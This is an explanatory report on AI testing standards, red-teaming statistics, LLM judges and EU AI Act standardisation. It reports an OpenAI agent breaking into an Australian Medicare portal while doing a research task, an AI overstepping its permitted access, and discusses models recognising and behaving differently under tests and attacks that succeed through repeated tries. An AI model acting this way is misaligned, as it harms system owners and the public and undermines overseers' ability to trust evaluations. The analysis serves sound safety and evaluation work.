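In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), the same researchers describe how they matched more than 1,000 governance documents to categories of risk and other subjects. Regulators can use this work to look for harms that existing rules neglect.

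### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). Officials said the agent was working on a health research task (Health Tech World, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026), which makes the breach look more like a side effect of that task than deliberate misuse.

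Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) counts four government systems that the agent reached. OpenAI discovered the activity in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and evaluation work. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, in an email to a public inbox. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the hack "unacceptable" and told Sam Altman he was disappointed by OpenAI's slow disclosure, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026).

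The closest category in ISO/IEC 25059 is intervenability. A tester would have checked how quickly an operator could stop the agent. That would have helped little here, because OpenAI took about two months to notice that anything had gone wrong.

CT-AI's table of model risks includes a category that fits well, "Model causes side-effects", and recommends "Side-effects testing" for it. However, version 2.0 dropped the lesson on side effects, so a tester would have had to look elsewhere for a method. The syllabus's red teaming would probably have missed the problem, because an agent can write an unobjectionable report on health statistics after breaking into a server to get them.

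AILuminate would not have prompted a relevant test because it scores a chatbot's replies, and a model that refuses to explain hacking might still hack something while doing another task. OWASP's guide does better because it covers unsafe autonomy, which would have led a tester to check whether the agent stayed within its permitted limits. Someone would still have had to place other people's computers outside those limits and give the agent a realistic opportunity to access them.

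The EU code's cyber offence category fits the Medicare breach imperfectly, because its definition concerns large-scale, sophisticated attacks and much of it deals with malicious people. Loss of control fits better, because it includes models that do not act as people intend. The code also lists "lawlessness", or acting without reasonable regard for legal duties or other people's protected interests, among the model tendencies that can create systemic risk. This is the closest description of the breach in any of the five schemes, and it should have prompted a test of whether the agent would break into a system to finish a task.

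Red teaming shortly before release, as CT-AI recommends, would have been too late if the agent broke in during training. Signatories to the EU code agree to assess models throughout development, but OpenAI had signed it in 2025 and the breach still happened. Having a suitable category for the behaviour therefore did not ensure that anyone caught it in time.

The slow response was another problem that no test of the agent could have caught. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, read OpenAI's email on 11 September but did not contact the company for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra. The EU code covers incident reporting in a separate commitment, but the other four schemes mainly concern the AI system's quality or behaviour.

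### Who chooses the categories

Sociotechnical researchers study AI systems together with the people and institutions around them. Several of them argue that whoever chooses a test's categories also decides which harms count.

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) compares red teaming with the early days of content moderation. Social media companies first relied on their own engineers and staff to judge what was harmful, with a rule that amounted to "Feel bad? Take it down". They often underestimated the harms to women and minorities. Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, see AI companies developing their lists of harms in a similar way, mostly out of public view.

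Outside experts help only if they bring different knowledge. OpenAI consulted more than 50 before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, but most came from cybersecurity or from trust and safety, the field that handles abuse on online platforms. Such a group will probably think of attacks by hackers before it thinks of harm to people in debt. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) warns that red teamers' identities and organisations may influence AI systems in subtle ways.

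In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) studied public accounts of six red-teaming exercises, covering work by Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and an event at DEF CON. Organisers often set a broad goal, such as finding "harmful" behaviour, hoping that testers would try many different things. But some testers with limited time kept returning to whichever harm was easiest to produce.

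The choice of team also affected the results. Experts explored different risks than crowds of volunteers or paid workers did, and in more detail. When language models carried out the attacks, the organisers relied on classifiers trained on existing examples of offensive text, which recognise only certain kinds of offence. Feffer and colleagues conclude that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", which reassures people without protecting them.

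They offer questions for red teams to answer. Before starting, a team should explain why it chose one vulnerability over others, how much risk is acceptable and which blind spots its members may share. Afterwards, it should record who will fix the problems and who will see the report. The bank's team could answer these questions in an afternoon, and thinking about its blind spots might lead it to invite the debt adviser.

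Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, object that most teams look for flaws in a single model. They recommend also testing the whole system throughout its development, because harm can arise from how models, users and their surroundings interact. The Medicare breach supports their recommendation, since testing the model with a list of prompts would not have covered its access to outside computers or the monitoring that failed to catch the breach promptly.

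Gillespie and colleagues warn that red teaming can psychologically harm the people who do it, because they have to provoke and read disturbing material. Anthropic once hired several hundred untrained workers to make a chatbot misbehave and then judge its answers. None of the five schemes requires testing how such work affects people, although "labour practices" in ISO/IEC 25059 could include it.

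### What a fixed list can do

Dropping fixed categories would not solve the critics' problem. Testers in Feffer and colleagues' case studies narrowed their own search when given vague instructions, and Weidinger and colleagues found similar clustering among attackers with more freedom. Testers without a written list still leave some harms out, and outsiders have no list to inspect.

A written list of harms lets people see when one is removed or downgraded. In March 2025, the third draft of the EU code moved discrimination from the compulsory list of risks to an optional one, as Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal, not optional* pointed out. Civil society groups protested to the Commission that month. If the drafters had only told companies to look for "serious harms", discrimination might have received just as little attention, but nobody could have pointed to a change in the text.

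Fixed categories also set a minimum. A company that has signed the EU code cannot decide that weapons are irrelevant to its new model, whereas ISO/IEC's test procedure would allow it to leave them off its list. Companies may do only the minimum, so the code also requires open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour.

The critics have a stronger argument when they ask who writes the list, because the quality of a fixed list depends on the people who wrote it and their willingness to change it. The bank's chatbot would be safer if debt advisers and former customers helped to choose the categories, and an annual review could add harms that appear in complaints.

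### Catastrophes and everyday harms

AI safety researchers can also narrow the list of harms that count. Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, helped chair the drafting of the EU code, and the code's four required risks closely match the main concerns of AI safety research.

Rights groups objected to this focus in the third draft. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argued that considering only risks from high-impact capabilities excluded harms to fundamental rights that the AI Act acknowledges. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the organisation's European branch told Euronews (2025) that dealing with the most serious of these risks "would remain optional". The joint letter *Civil society’s urgent warning* (Center for Democracy & Technology, 2025) also objected to making it voluntary to address child sexual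 abuse material and intimate images shared without consent.

Some developers disliked the list for other reasons. In *EU AI Act*, a comment on the same draft, Hugging Face favoured focusing on more immediate risks over trying to predict technology years ahead. The company feared that the chosen systemic risks would exclude smaller developers and researchers.

The final code partly addresses the rights groups' complaint. Companies must now draw on examples such as discrimination and privacy when they compile their longer list, but the filter can still remove them before anyone runs a test.

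The drafters had a legal reason for the filter: the AI Act defines systemic risk in terms of high-impact capabilities. The Act also has separate rules for high-risk systems, including many that affect fundamental rights. Those rules may therefore address harms that the code's required list omits.

Safety researchers can also argue that a catastrophe deserves priority even if it is unlikely. Suppose a chatbot with 100 million users gives 0.1% of them bad financial advice each year, at an average cost of £200. The annual loss is:

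100,000,000 × 0.001 × £200 = £20 million

Now suppose the same model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that costs £1 trillion. The expected loss is £100 million, five times the expected loss from the bad advice. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss falls to £10 million, and the bad advice becomes the larger problem. Nobody can estimate the chance of such a disaster precisely enough to tell which problem is larger. The case for testing catastrophic risks therefore also depends on the fact that people can recover from many bad decisions but not from every disaster.

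Researchers need not ignore everyday harms, and many do not. The Center for Democracy & Technology noted that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* recognised privacy and environmental risks as systemic. The focus narrowed when the code's drafters had to turn broad concerns into a short list of compulsory assessments. They kept loss of control and left out discrimination. ISTQB instead kept its lesson on bias and dropped the one on reward hacking.

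The time and money needed to test for discrimination are a poor reason for leaving it off the compulsory list. A laboratory trial like Hong and colleagues' takes months and over a hundred participants, but in a few hours a computer can change the applicant's gender in 10,000 requests for career advice and compare the answers. Testing every possible use of a general-purpose model would take far longer, but a small set of tests for common uses such as job applications, medical questions and loans would take little money or staff away from the work on weapons.

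## What a passed test shows

Once a company has chosen which harms to test for, it must decide what result is good enough. The CT-AI syllabus, by Dussa-Zieger and colleagues, gives a sample acceptance criterion for a chatbot. The chatbot must score at least 95% in an internal red-teaming assessment to show that it refuses to generate content promoting violence, self-harm or hate speech.

Suppose the bank adopts this criterion. Its red team sends the chatbot 200 hostile prompts, and the chatbot responds properly to 190 of them. That is exactly 95%, so the chatbot passes. But the criterion doesn't specify how many prompts to send, how often to try each one, who chooses them or who judges the answers. A different choice on any of these points could turn the pass into a fail.

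### How much 200 prompts can establish

If the team sent another 200 prompts of the same kind, the score would probably be a little different. What the bank wants to know is the true pass rate, which is the score the chatbot would get if the team could send every possible prompt of that kind. The Wilson interval, a standard formula that works well for scores near 100%, gives a range of plausible values:

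(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed score, *n* is the number of prompts and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For the bank's chatbot, this comes to:

(0.9596 ± 0.0317) ÷ 1.0192 ≈ 0.91 to 0.97

The true pass rate could therefore be as low as 91%, which would mean nearly twice as many failures as the criterion allows. The chatbot would need at least 197 passes out of 200 for the whole range to be above 95%.

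Section 6.1.3 of the syllabus addresses this by using a margin of error and a confidence level to set the number of tests. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues want the final report to give a result such as "94% ±4%" at 95% confidence, so that whoever decides on release can see the range. If the bank ran the 601 tests in their example and the chatbot passed 571, the range would narrow to about 93% to 96%. However, their red-teaming criterion has no margin of error or confidence level.

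If a test sets only a pass mark, a chatbot that falls short of it can also pass through repeated attempts. A chatbot with a true pass rate of 92% has about a 7% chance of scoring 95% or more on 200 prompts. If the bank changed nothing and repeated the test with new prompts, the chatbot would have about an even chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

A system that passes every test may still fail sometimes. If it passes 300 independent tests, a tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 1%, by the same arithmetic as the syllabus's rule of 299 tests. For other large numbers of tests, dividing 3 by the number of tests closely approximates this upper limit.

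A 1% failure rate sounds low, but an attacker can keep trying. The chance of at least one failure in 100 independent tries is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

| Tests with no failures | Failure rate the tester cannot rule out | Chance of at least one failure in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

To rule out a failure rate of one in a million, the bank would need about three million tests without a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes a method that needs fewer tests. It estimates how likely each test query is to bring out a bad behaviour, then extrapolates from the most dangerous queries to the far larger number that a released model will receive. The forecast's accuracy depends on how closely future queries resemble past ones.

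### One try or 392

Many published comparisons of attack success rates, the share of attacks that succeed, don't account for the effect of repeated tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such rates can be compared only if they measure the same thing and measure it accurately.

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported an 89% success rate on harmful requests for its new attack, against 31% for an established one. The established attack had produced one final answer per request, while the new one had produced 392 and picked the most promising. If a request has a 1% chance of working on each try, it has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the gap may be weak evidence of which attack is better. They compare this to judging a new medicine by how many patients survive two years and the old one by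 how many survive three.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how well an attacker could do just by repeating requests. An earlier study had sent 160 plain requests to a version of Meta's Llama 2 model, once each, and 31% succeeded. When Chouldechova's team sent the same requests up to 50 times each, with the model's answers set to vary widely, the success rate rose to 83%. The best of 17 specially designed attacks in the earlier study had a success rate of 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but an attacker who knows no tricks can evidently do almost as well by repeating requests.

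An average over single tries can hide this weakness. Suppose two chatbots each fail on 20% of single tries. The first has a 20% chance of failing on any prompt, while the second always fails on a fifth of the prompts and never on the rest. With ten tries at each prompt, the first would fail at least once on about 89% of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰), but the second would still fail on only 20%. Under the bank's criterion, the two would count as equally safe.

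### What the prompts represent

The Wilson interval applies only to the kind of prompt that the team sampled. If the team wrote its 200 prompts in English, the result doesn't show how the chatbot responds in Welsh. A test made up of crude insults is also weak evidence of how it responds to a patient attacker who builds up to a request over 20 messages. If the chatbot scores 95%, the share of customers' conversations that are safe is probably much higher, because red teamers deliberately pick prompts that customers rarely send, and most customers aren't attacking the chatbot.

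Two hundred prompts may also contain much less information than they seem to. Suppose the team had 20 ideas and wrote each in ten different ways. A chatbot that resists one version will probably resist the others, so the results are not independent. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of versions of each idea and *r* measures how alike their results are, from 0 to 1. If *r* is 0.5, the bank's test is worth:

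200 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 36 independent prompts

A 95% score then has a range of about 83% to 99%. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a study of medical AI agents, avoids false precision in another way. It calculates its ranges by resampling 162 tasks thousands of times, always keeping the runs from each task together.

Some prompts don't test for the harm they are meant to test for. The 160 requests in the earlier study were supposed to break the usage policies of large AI companies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps and another asked how paid adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts on political activities against OpenAI's policy and found that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A chatbot would score as dangerous for answering all ten and as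 safe for refusing them all, even though refusing would make it less useful.

### When the judge is wrong

A bank that sends thousands of prompts will probably use an AI model to judge the answers. As the scan of the bank's chatbot showed, judges miss some real failures and flag some harmless answers. A judge's recall and false-positive rate together determine the failure rate that the bank will see on average:

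measured rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the chatbot really fails on 8% of prompts, and the judge flags half of the failures and 1% of the harmless answers. The measured failure rate is 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.01 × 0.92, or 4.9%, so the chatbot scores 95.1% and passes. Now suppose a safer chatbot fails on 2% of prompts, but its judge flags 90% of the failures and 4% of the harmless answers. Its measured failure rate is 5.7%, so it scores 94.3% and does not pass.

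Using the same judge for both chatbots doesn't solve the problem, because a judge may read one chatbot's style better than another's. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. They also cite a real case in which changing the judge reversed the ranking. A judge that followed fixed rules scored one attack as succeeding less often on Anthropic's Claude Haiku than on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (24% against 40%), while ChatGPT scored it as succeeding more often on Haiku (64% against 36%).

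An ISO/IEC standard could specify the prompts, the number of tries and the judge, and the resulting comparison between systems could still be wrong. The standard would also have to require testers to measure the judge's mistakes separately for each system.

If the bank knows how often its judge errs, it can correct the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula from 1978 that medical researchers used to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Rearranged for failures, it is:

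true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

For the first chatbot, this gives (0.0492 − 0.01) ÷ (0.5 − 0.01), which recovers the true 8%. To find the judge's error rates, people have to label some of the answers themselves. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labelled answers narrow the 95% range to less than ten percentage points. Sending the chatbot more prompts cannot replace these labels, because the bank would still be unsure of the true rate if it was unsure of the judge's error rates.

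The correction fails when a judge is hardly better than chance, because the formula divides by the difference between recall and the false-positive rate, which is then almost zero. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that this can happen in red teaming. In the study, one AI judge picked out 6,642 apparently harmful replies from five kinds of attack on four openly available models. People then read the replies and rated only 1,437, or 22%, as harmful. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges averaged under 60% accuracy, when guessing would have scored 50%. The judges were sometimes almost unanimously wrong, so taking a vote among them would not have fixed the problem.

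These replies were harder to judge than most because the first judge had already filtered out the plain refusals, which any judge should recognise. The result still casts doubt on attack success rates, since an attack that makes up to 10,000 tries, as one of the five did, gives the judge up to 10,000 chances to raise a false alarm. In one comparison, this attack had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction.

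The researchers offer a more reliable benchmark that keeps only the 41 harmful requests, out of 100, on which judges did best. Average accuracy rises to 70%, but harms that are hard to judge drop out of the test. The researchers suspect that safety tests already favour harms that are easy to judge, and say that subtle propaganda, for example, may be harder to detect than explicit violence.

Judge errors are a bigger problem with agents, because the judge has to read a long record of actions instead of one reply. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates cannot in general be carried over from one agent to another. It recommends correcting a score only when the labelled examples cover the agent under test, and otherwise reporting a range of possible results. If the bank measured its judge's error rates on the customer chatbot, it would have to measure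 them again before using the judge on the debt-collection agent.

### The validity of 445 benchmarks

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem with tests of intelligence and personality. They use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of construct validity in AI benchmarks.

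The review started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Keyword searches, an AI model and human reviewers narrowed these to 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts then answered 21 questions about each benchmark, covering what its creators said it measured, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its creators concluded.

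| What the experts looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| At least some random sampling of tasks | 17.1% |
| Estimates of uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Almost every paper had at least one weakness. Of the benchmarks that defined what they measured, 47.8% used a contested definition, and Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example. Some 27% took at least part of their material from whatever was easy to obtain, which can distort a score in ways that are hard to see. For instance, a maths benchmark built from an exam that bans calculators contains numbers that the examiners chose to be easy, so its score won't predict how well a model performs on harder ones.

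One expert did most of the reviewing for each paper, and in a sample of 46 papers that two experts reviewed, they agreed only moderately. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, and the review left out tests that companies publish without submitting to a conference. It therefore doesn't show how good the bank's red-teaming assessment or an AI company's internal tests would be. But if five in six benchmarks at leading conferences give no measure of uncertainty, a buyer shouldn't assume that a vendor's scorecard does better.

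Software testers are well placed to help because the CT-AI syllabus covers representative sampling, margins of error and confidence levels, which most of these researchers left out. The syllabus is weaker on how to tell whether a score measures safety.

### Rude replies and weapons guidance

Suppose two chatbots each fail on 10 of 200 prompts. The first gives ten rude replies, while the second gives nine rude replies and one with usable instructions for making a nerve agent. Both score 95%, because a pass rate counts every failure equally.

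One response is to weight failures by severity. The bank might count a rude reply as 1 point, dangerous debt advice as 50 and usable weapons guidance as 100,000. The first chatbot then scores 10 points and the second 100,009. This separates them clearly, but somebody has to choose the weights. With any finite weights, a company could also offset a small rise in the risk of weapons guidance by making its chatbot much more polite.

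Separate limits for each kind of failure prevent that trade. The bank could accept rude replies to 5% of hostile prompts, dangerous debt advice in response to 1%, and no usable weapons guidance. Each limit needs enough relevant prompts to test it. If only ten of the 200 prompts concern weapons and the chatbot refuses all ten, the bank can't rule out a failure rate of 26% on such prompts. It would need about 3,000 weapons prompts, all refused, to lower that figure to 0.1%.

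The judge's accuracy also needs to be broken down by severity, because a judge that catches 95% of all failures might miss most of the worst ones. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* grades medical errors by the harm they could do and reports separately how often AI judges miss errors in the most harmful class.

For the most serious harms, even 3,000 refusals are weak evidence of safety, because an attacker may find a kind of prompt that the test did not include. Safety researchers therefore also test what a model can do without its safeguards and combine the results in a safety case.

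### Models that recognise tests

All the calculations above assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. That is a safe assumption for most software, because a payment system can't distinguish a tester's transaction from a customer's unless someone programs it to. But Bengio and colleagues report that AI models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. They warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

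A model may pick up on signs that it is being tested, such as an artificial scenario or an implausible customer name, but its reasoning doesn't always mention the possibility of a test. In the June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported "significant" rates of this awareness, which was "not always verbalized". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that in all six models it studied, internal activity differed between test prompts and ordinary ones.

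A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. Anthropic found a modest effect when it suppressed the internal signs of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model became somewhat more willing to help with misuse, which suggests that ordinary tests may make it look safer than it is. But suspecting a test may also be part of how the model recognises misuse, and then it would be just as suspicious of a real criminal. Mowshowitz thought this should not be hard to check.

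More testing doesn't help if the effect is real. Suppose a chatbot fails on 1% of prompts when it suspects a test and on 5% when it doesn't. After 10,000 recognisable tests, the bank would estimate a failure rate of about 0.8% to 1.2%, far below the 5% rate when the chatbot doesn't suspect a test. More realistic tests should help, such as ones based on real conversations with the customers' details changed. *A Calibrated Instrument* reports at least one case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. The 95% criterion doesn't let an evaluator withhold a result, because every score counts as a pass or a fail.

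### The testers' reply

A software tester could accept all of this and still defend the threshold because it makes someone accountable, even if it measures safety badly. Without a threshold, a manager under pressure to release can call any results good enough. If the bank has written down a threshold of 95% in advance and the chatbot scores 91%, the manager can still release it, but has to overrule the threshold openly and may later have to explain why.

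The tester could also write a better criterion with the methods the syllabus already teaches:

- The team sends 600 new prompts, based on a random sample of customers' questions and known attacks, and the chatbot must respond properly to at least 581. This puts the whole 95% range above a 95% pass rate.
- The team tries each prompt ten times, and a single bad answer counts as a failure.
- People check every answer that the judge flags and a random sample of those it doesn't.
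- The chatbot must never encourage self-harm in a separate set of 3,000 prompts.
- If the chatbot misses any of these targets, only a named director can approve its release.

This would cost the bank more than a default scan but far less than a laboratory trial. It would still miss harms that aren't on the list, and the chatbot could still detect that it was being tested.

Testing can also continue after release. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues treat an updated model as a new system that normally needs a fresh round of tests, so the old version's score should not be applied to it. They also teach drift testing, which compares a system's outputs in use with feedback from its users and raises an alarm when the difference passes a threshold. A fraudster's new trick might not have existed when the red team wrote its prompts, but it will appear in the bank's records once someone uses it. Monitoring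 also covers the chatbot's behavior with real customers, when it is less likely to respond as if it were being tested.

Feedback is clearer for some systems than for others. The loan model's predictions can eventually be checked, because customers either repay or don't. But a customer who receives bad debt advice may follow it for a year without knowing it was bad, and a swindler who gets help from the chatbot will not report it.

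The bank can also have people read a random sample of conversations, which *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends for agents. The paper suggests tracking the results with a confidence sequence, a type of range that stays valid however often the tester checks it. With an ordinary 95% range, a tester who checks every day will eventually see a false alarm.

A random sample measures common failures well but often misses rare ones. If the chatbot has a million conversations a year and gives dangerous advice in one in 100,000, about ten customers will receive it. Staff who read 1,000 conversations chosen at random have about a 1% chance of seeing any of those ten, so the bank is more likely to learn of the problem from a complaint.

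## How laws and contracts give testing standards force

The bank could ignore every test described so far, because ISO, ISTQB and OWASP cannot make anyone follow their documents. A voluntary document can become an obligation when legislators build it into a law, or when customers or insurers make it a condition of doing business. The European Union has the most elaborate legal route.

### From the AI Act to a presumption of conformity

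Suppose the bank starts lending in Ireland, where the EU's AI Act applies. The European Commission's guide to the law, *AI Act*, lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan as a high-risk use of AI. The law requires providers of such systems to manage risks, use suitable data and ensure that people can oversee them. It doesn't set a limit on bias or a minimum number of tests.

European standards are supposed to supply that detail. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission explained how a standard acquires legal effect:

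1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies for standards on particular legal requirements. For AI, it asked CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, in 2023 and revised the request in 2025.
2. Experts in a joint committee, JTC 21, write drafts. Commission officials attend as observers, but don't write the text or vote.
3. The draft goes to a public enquiry. Anyone from a member country can comment, even without belonging to a standards body, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), from the European Trade Union Confederation.
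4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and its original request.
5. If satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

A company that follows the referenced standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities.

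If an Irish regulator suspects that the bank's loan model treats one district unfairly, and the bank has followed a referenced standard on bias, the regulator has to show that the model breaks the law. If the bank has used its own methods, it has to show that they meet the legal requirements. The standard is voluntary, but not following it means more work and more legal risk for the bank.

Most high-risk systems can launch without outside approval. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, points out that most providers can assess their own systems. The wording of the standard therefore matters a great deal, because the provider may be the only one to apply it until something goes wrong.

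### Standards that two laboratories can repeat

The Commission reviews draft standards against a checklist. Requirements should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Tests should be reproducible, and their results objectively verifiable. Requirements should also concern the product's design and properties, not its maker's competence or resources.

These rules work well for an electric heater, since two laboratories that test the same heater should reach the same verdict. They also suit the metamorphic test for district bias, because anyone with the loan model and the same 10,000 applications can repeat it. They suit red teaming less well, because two skilled testers may explore the same system differently and find different failures. A standard can require a company to do red teaming, but it is hard to write a reproducible test of whether the company did it well.

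The rule about competence also makes it awkward to require certified testers in a harmonised standard. But the Commission can't apply this rule very strictly, because the first standard it approved under the AI Act concerns how a company organises its work.

Standards can also regulate process too heavily. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a focus on process "tends to make enforcement of an outcome harder". Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, described a company that takes every required step to find and reduce bias in its data and still has a biased system. That company would have a presumption of conformity, and the people it harmed would have to hope that a regulator could overcome that presumption.

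### One standard in force

EN 18286, on quality management systems, is the only AI Act standard to have gained legal effect so far. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's reference gave it legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life. The standard can help the bank decide who is responsible for testing and which records to keep.

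The standards that come closer to testing are unfinished. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists separate drafts on risk management, bias, datasets, human oversight and cybersecurity. It lists the 42119 series on AI testing among ISO/IEC's projects, not the European committee's main ones. The European bodies can adopt international standards, so parts of the series could still gain legal effect in Europe, but only after the usual Commission review.

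The committee missed its April 2025 deadline for delivering the standards and a second deadline in August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and CEN and CENELEC could publish a draft without the usual final vote if it did well in the public enquiry. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reports that the two bodies also postponed new projects unrelated to the Commission's request.

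Skipping the vote saves time but delays fixes for problems that people find late. CEN and CENELEC said that in such cases they would address comments from the enquiry in the standard's next version. A debt adviser might point out during the enquiry that a draft doesn't cover bad advice, and the standard could still take effect unchanged.

The standards were meant to be ready by the end of 2026. But the draft on risk management, which will affect what companies test for, was open for comment in Germany until 11 November, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards body DIN.

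### New deadlines for high-risk systems

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as the loan model, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products (Council of the EU, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The missing standards were one reason for the delay.

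The Commission had proposed a more flexible timetable that could have applied the rules earlier if standards and guidance were ready. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates because they were clearer and more predictable. Fixed dates also remove an incentive to draft standards slowly. Under the Commission's plan, slow drafting could have postponed the law, and some of the drafters work for companies that the law will regulate.

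But the bank may now have to obey the law before the relevant standards exist. The AI Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" to fill such a gap. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to write any, though it was considering guidance and said it would revisit that decision if the finished standards proved inadequate.

### The route for general-purpose models

The bank's chatbot runs on a general-purpose model, whose developer has separate duties under the AI Act. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for these models. Developers can follow the code of practice, which requires them to assess four specified risks, but according to Parliament's briefing, only harmonised standards can give a presumption of conformity.

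| | The bank's loan model | The model behind its chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Document to follow | Harmonised standards | Code of practice |
| State in late 2026 | One in force, the rest in preparation | Complete since July 2025 |
| Benefit of following it | Presumption of conformity with the requirements covered | A recognised way to show compliance, without the presumption |
| When the duties apply | From December 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

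The code can regulate people and resources more freely than a harmonised standard can. It requires a company to decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that it is effective. These people must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses these duties and adds a checklist for companies. The resource requirements matter for dangerous-capability evaluations because a team without enough computing time can't draw out a model's full ability, however good its written procedure is.

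Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. These powers let the regulator examine what a model did, while an auditor applying a process standard may look mainly at the company's documents. For now, the voluntary code therefore has stronger enforcement behind it than the standards for high-risk systems.

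### Certificates as a condition of sale

A customer can require a supplier to follow a standard even when no law does, as James Christie feared would happen with ISO/IEC 29119. AI buyers can now ask for certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how an organisation manages its AI work. A certification body audits the organisation's policies, responsibilities and risk assessments, then issues a certificate. Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certification bodies.

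The bank could buy chatbots only from suppliers with this certificate. That would exclude suppliers who have never thought about risk, but the bank would learn little about any particular chatbot, because two suppliers with equally good management systems could sell products that fail at very different rates.

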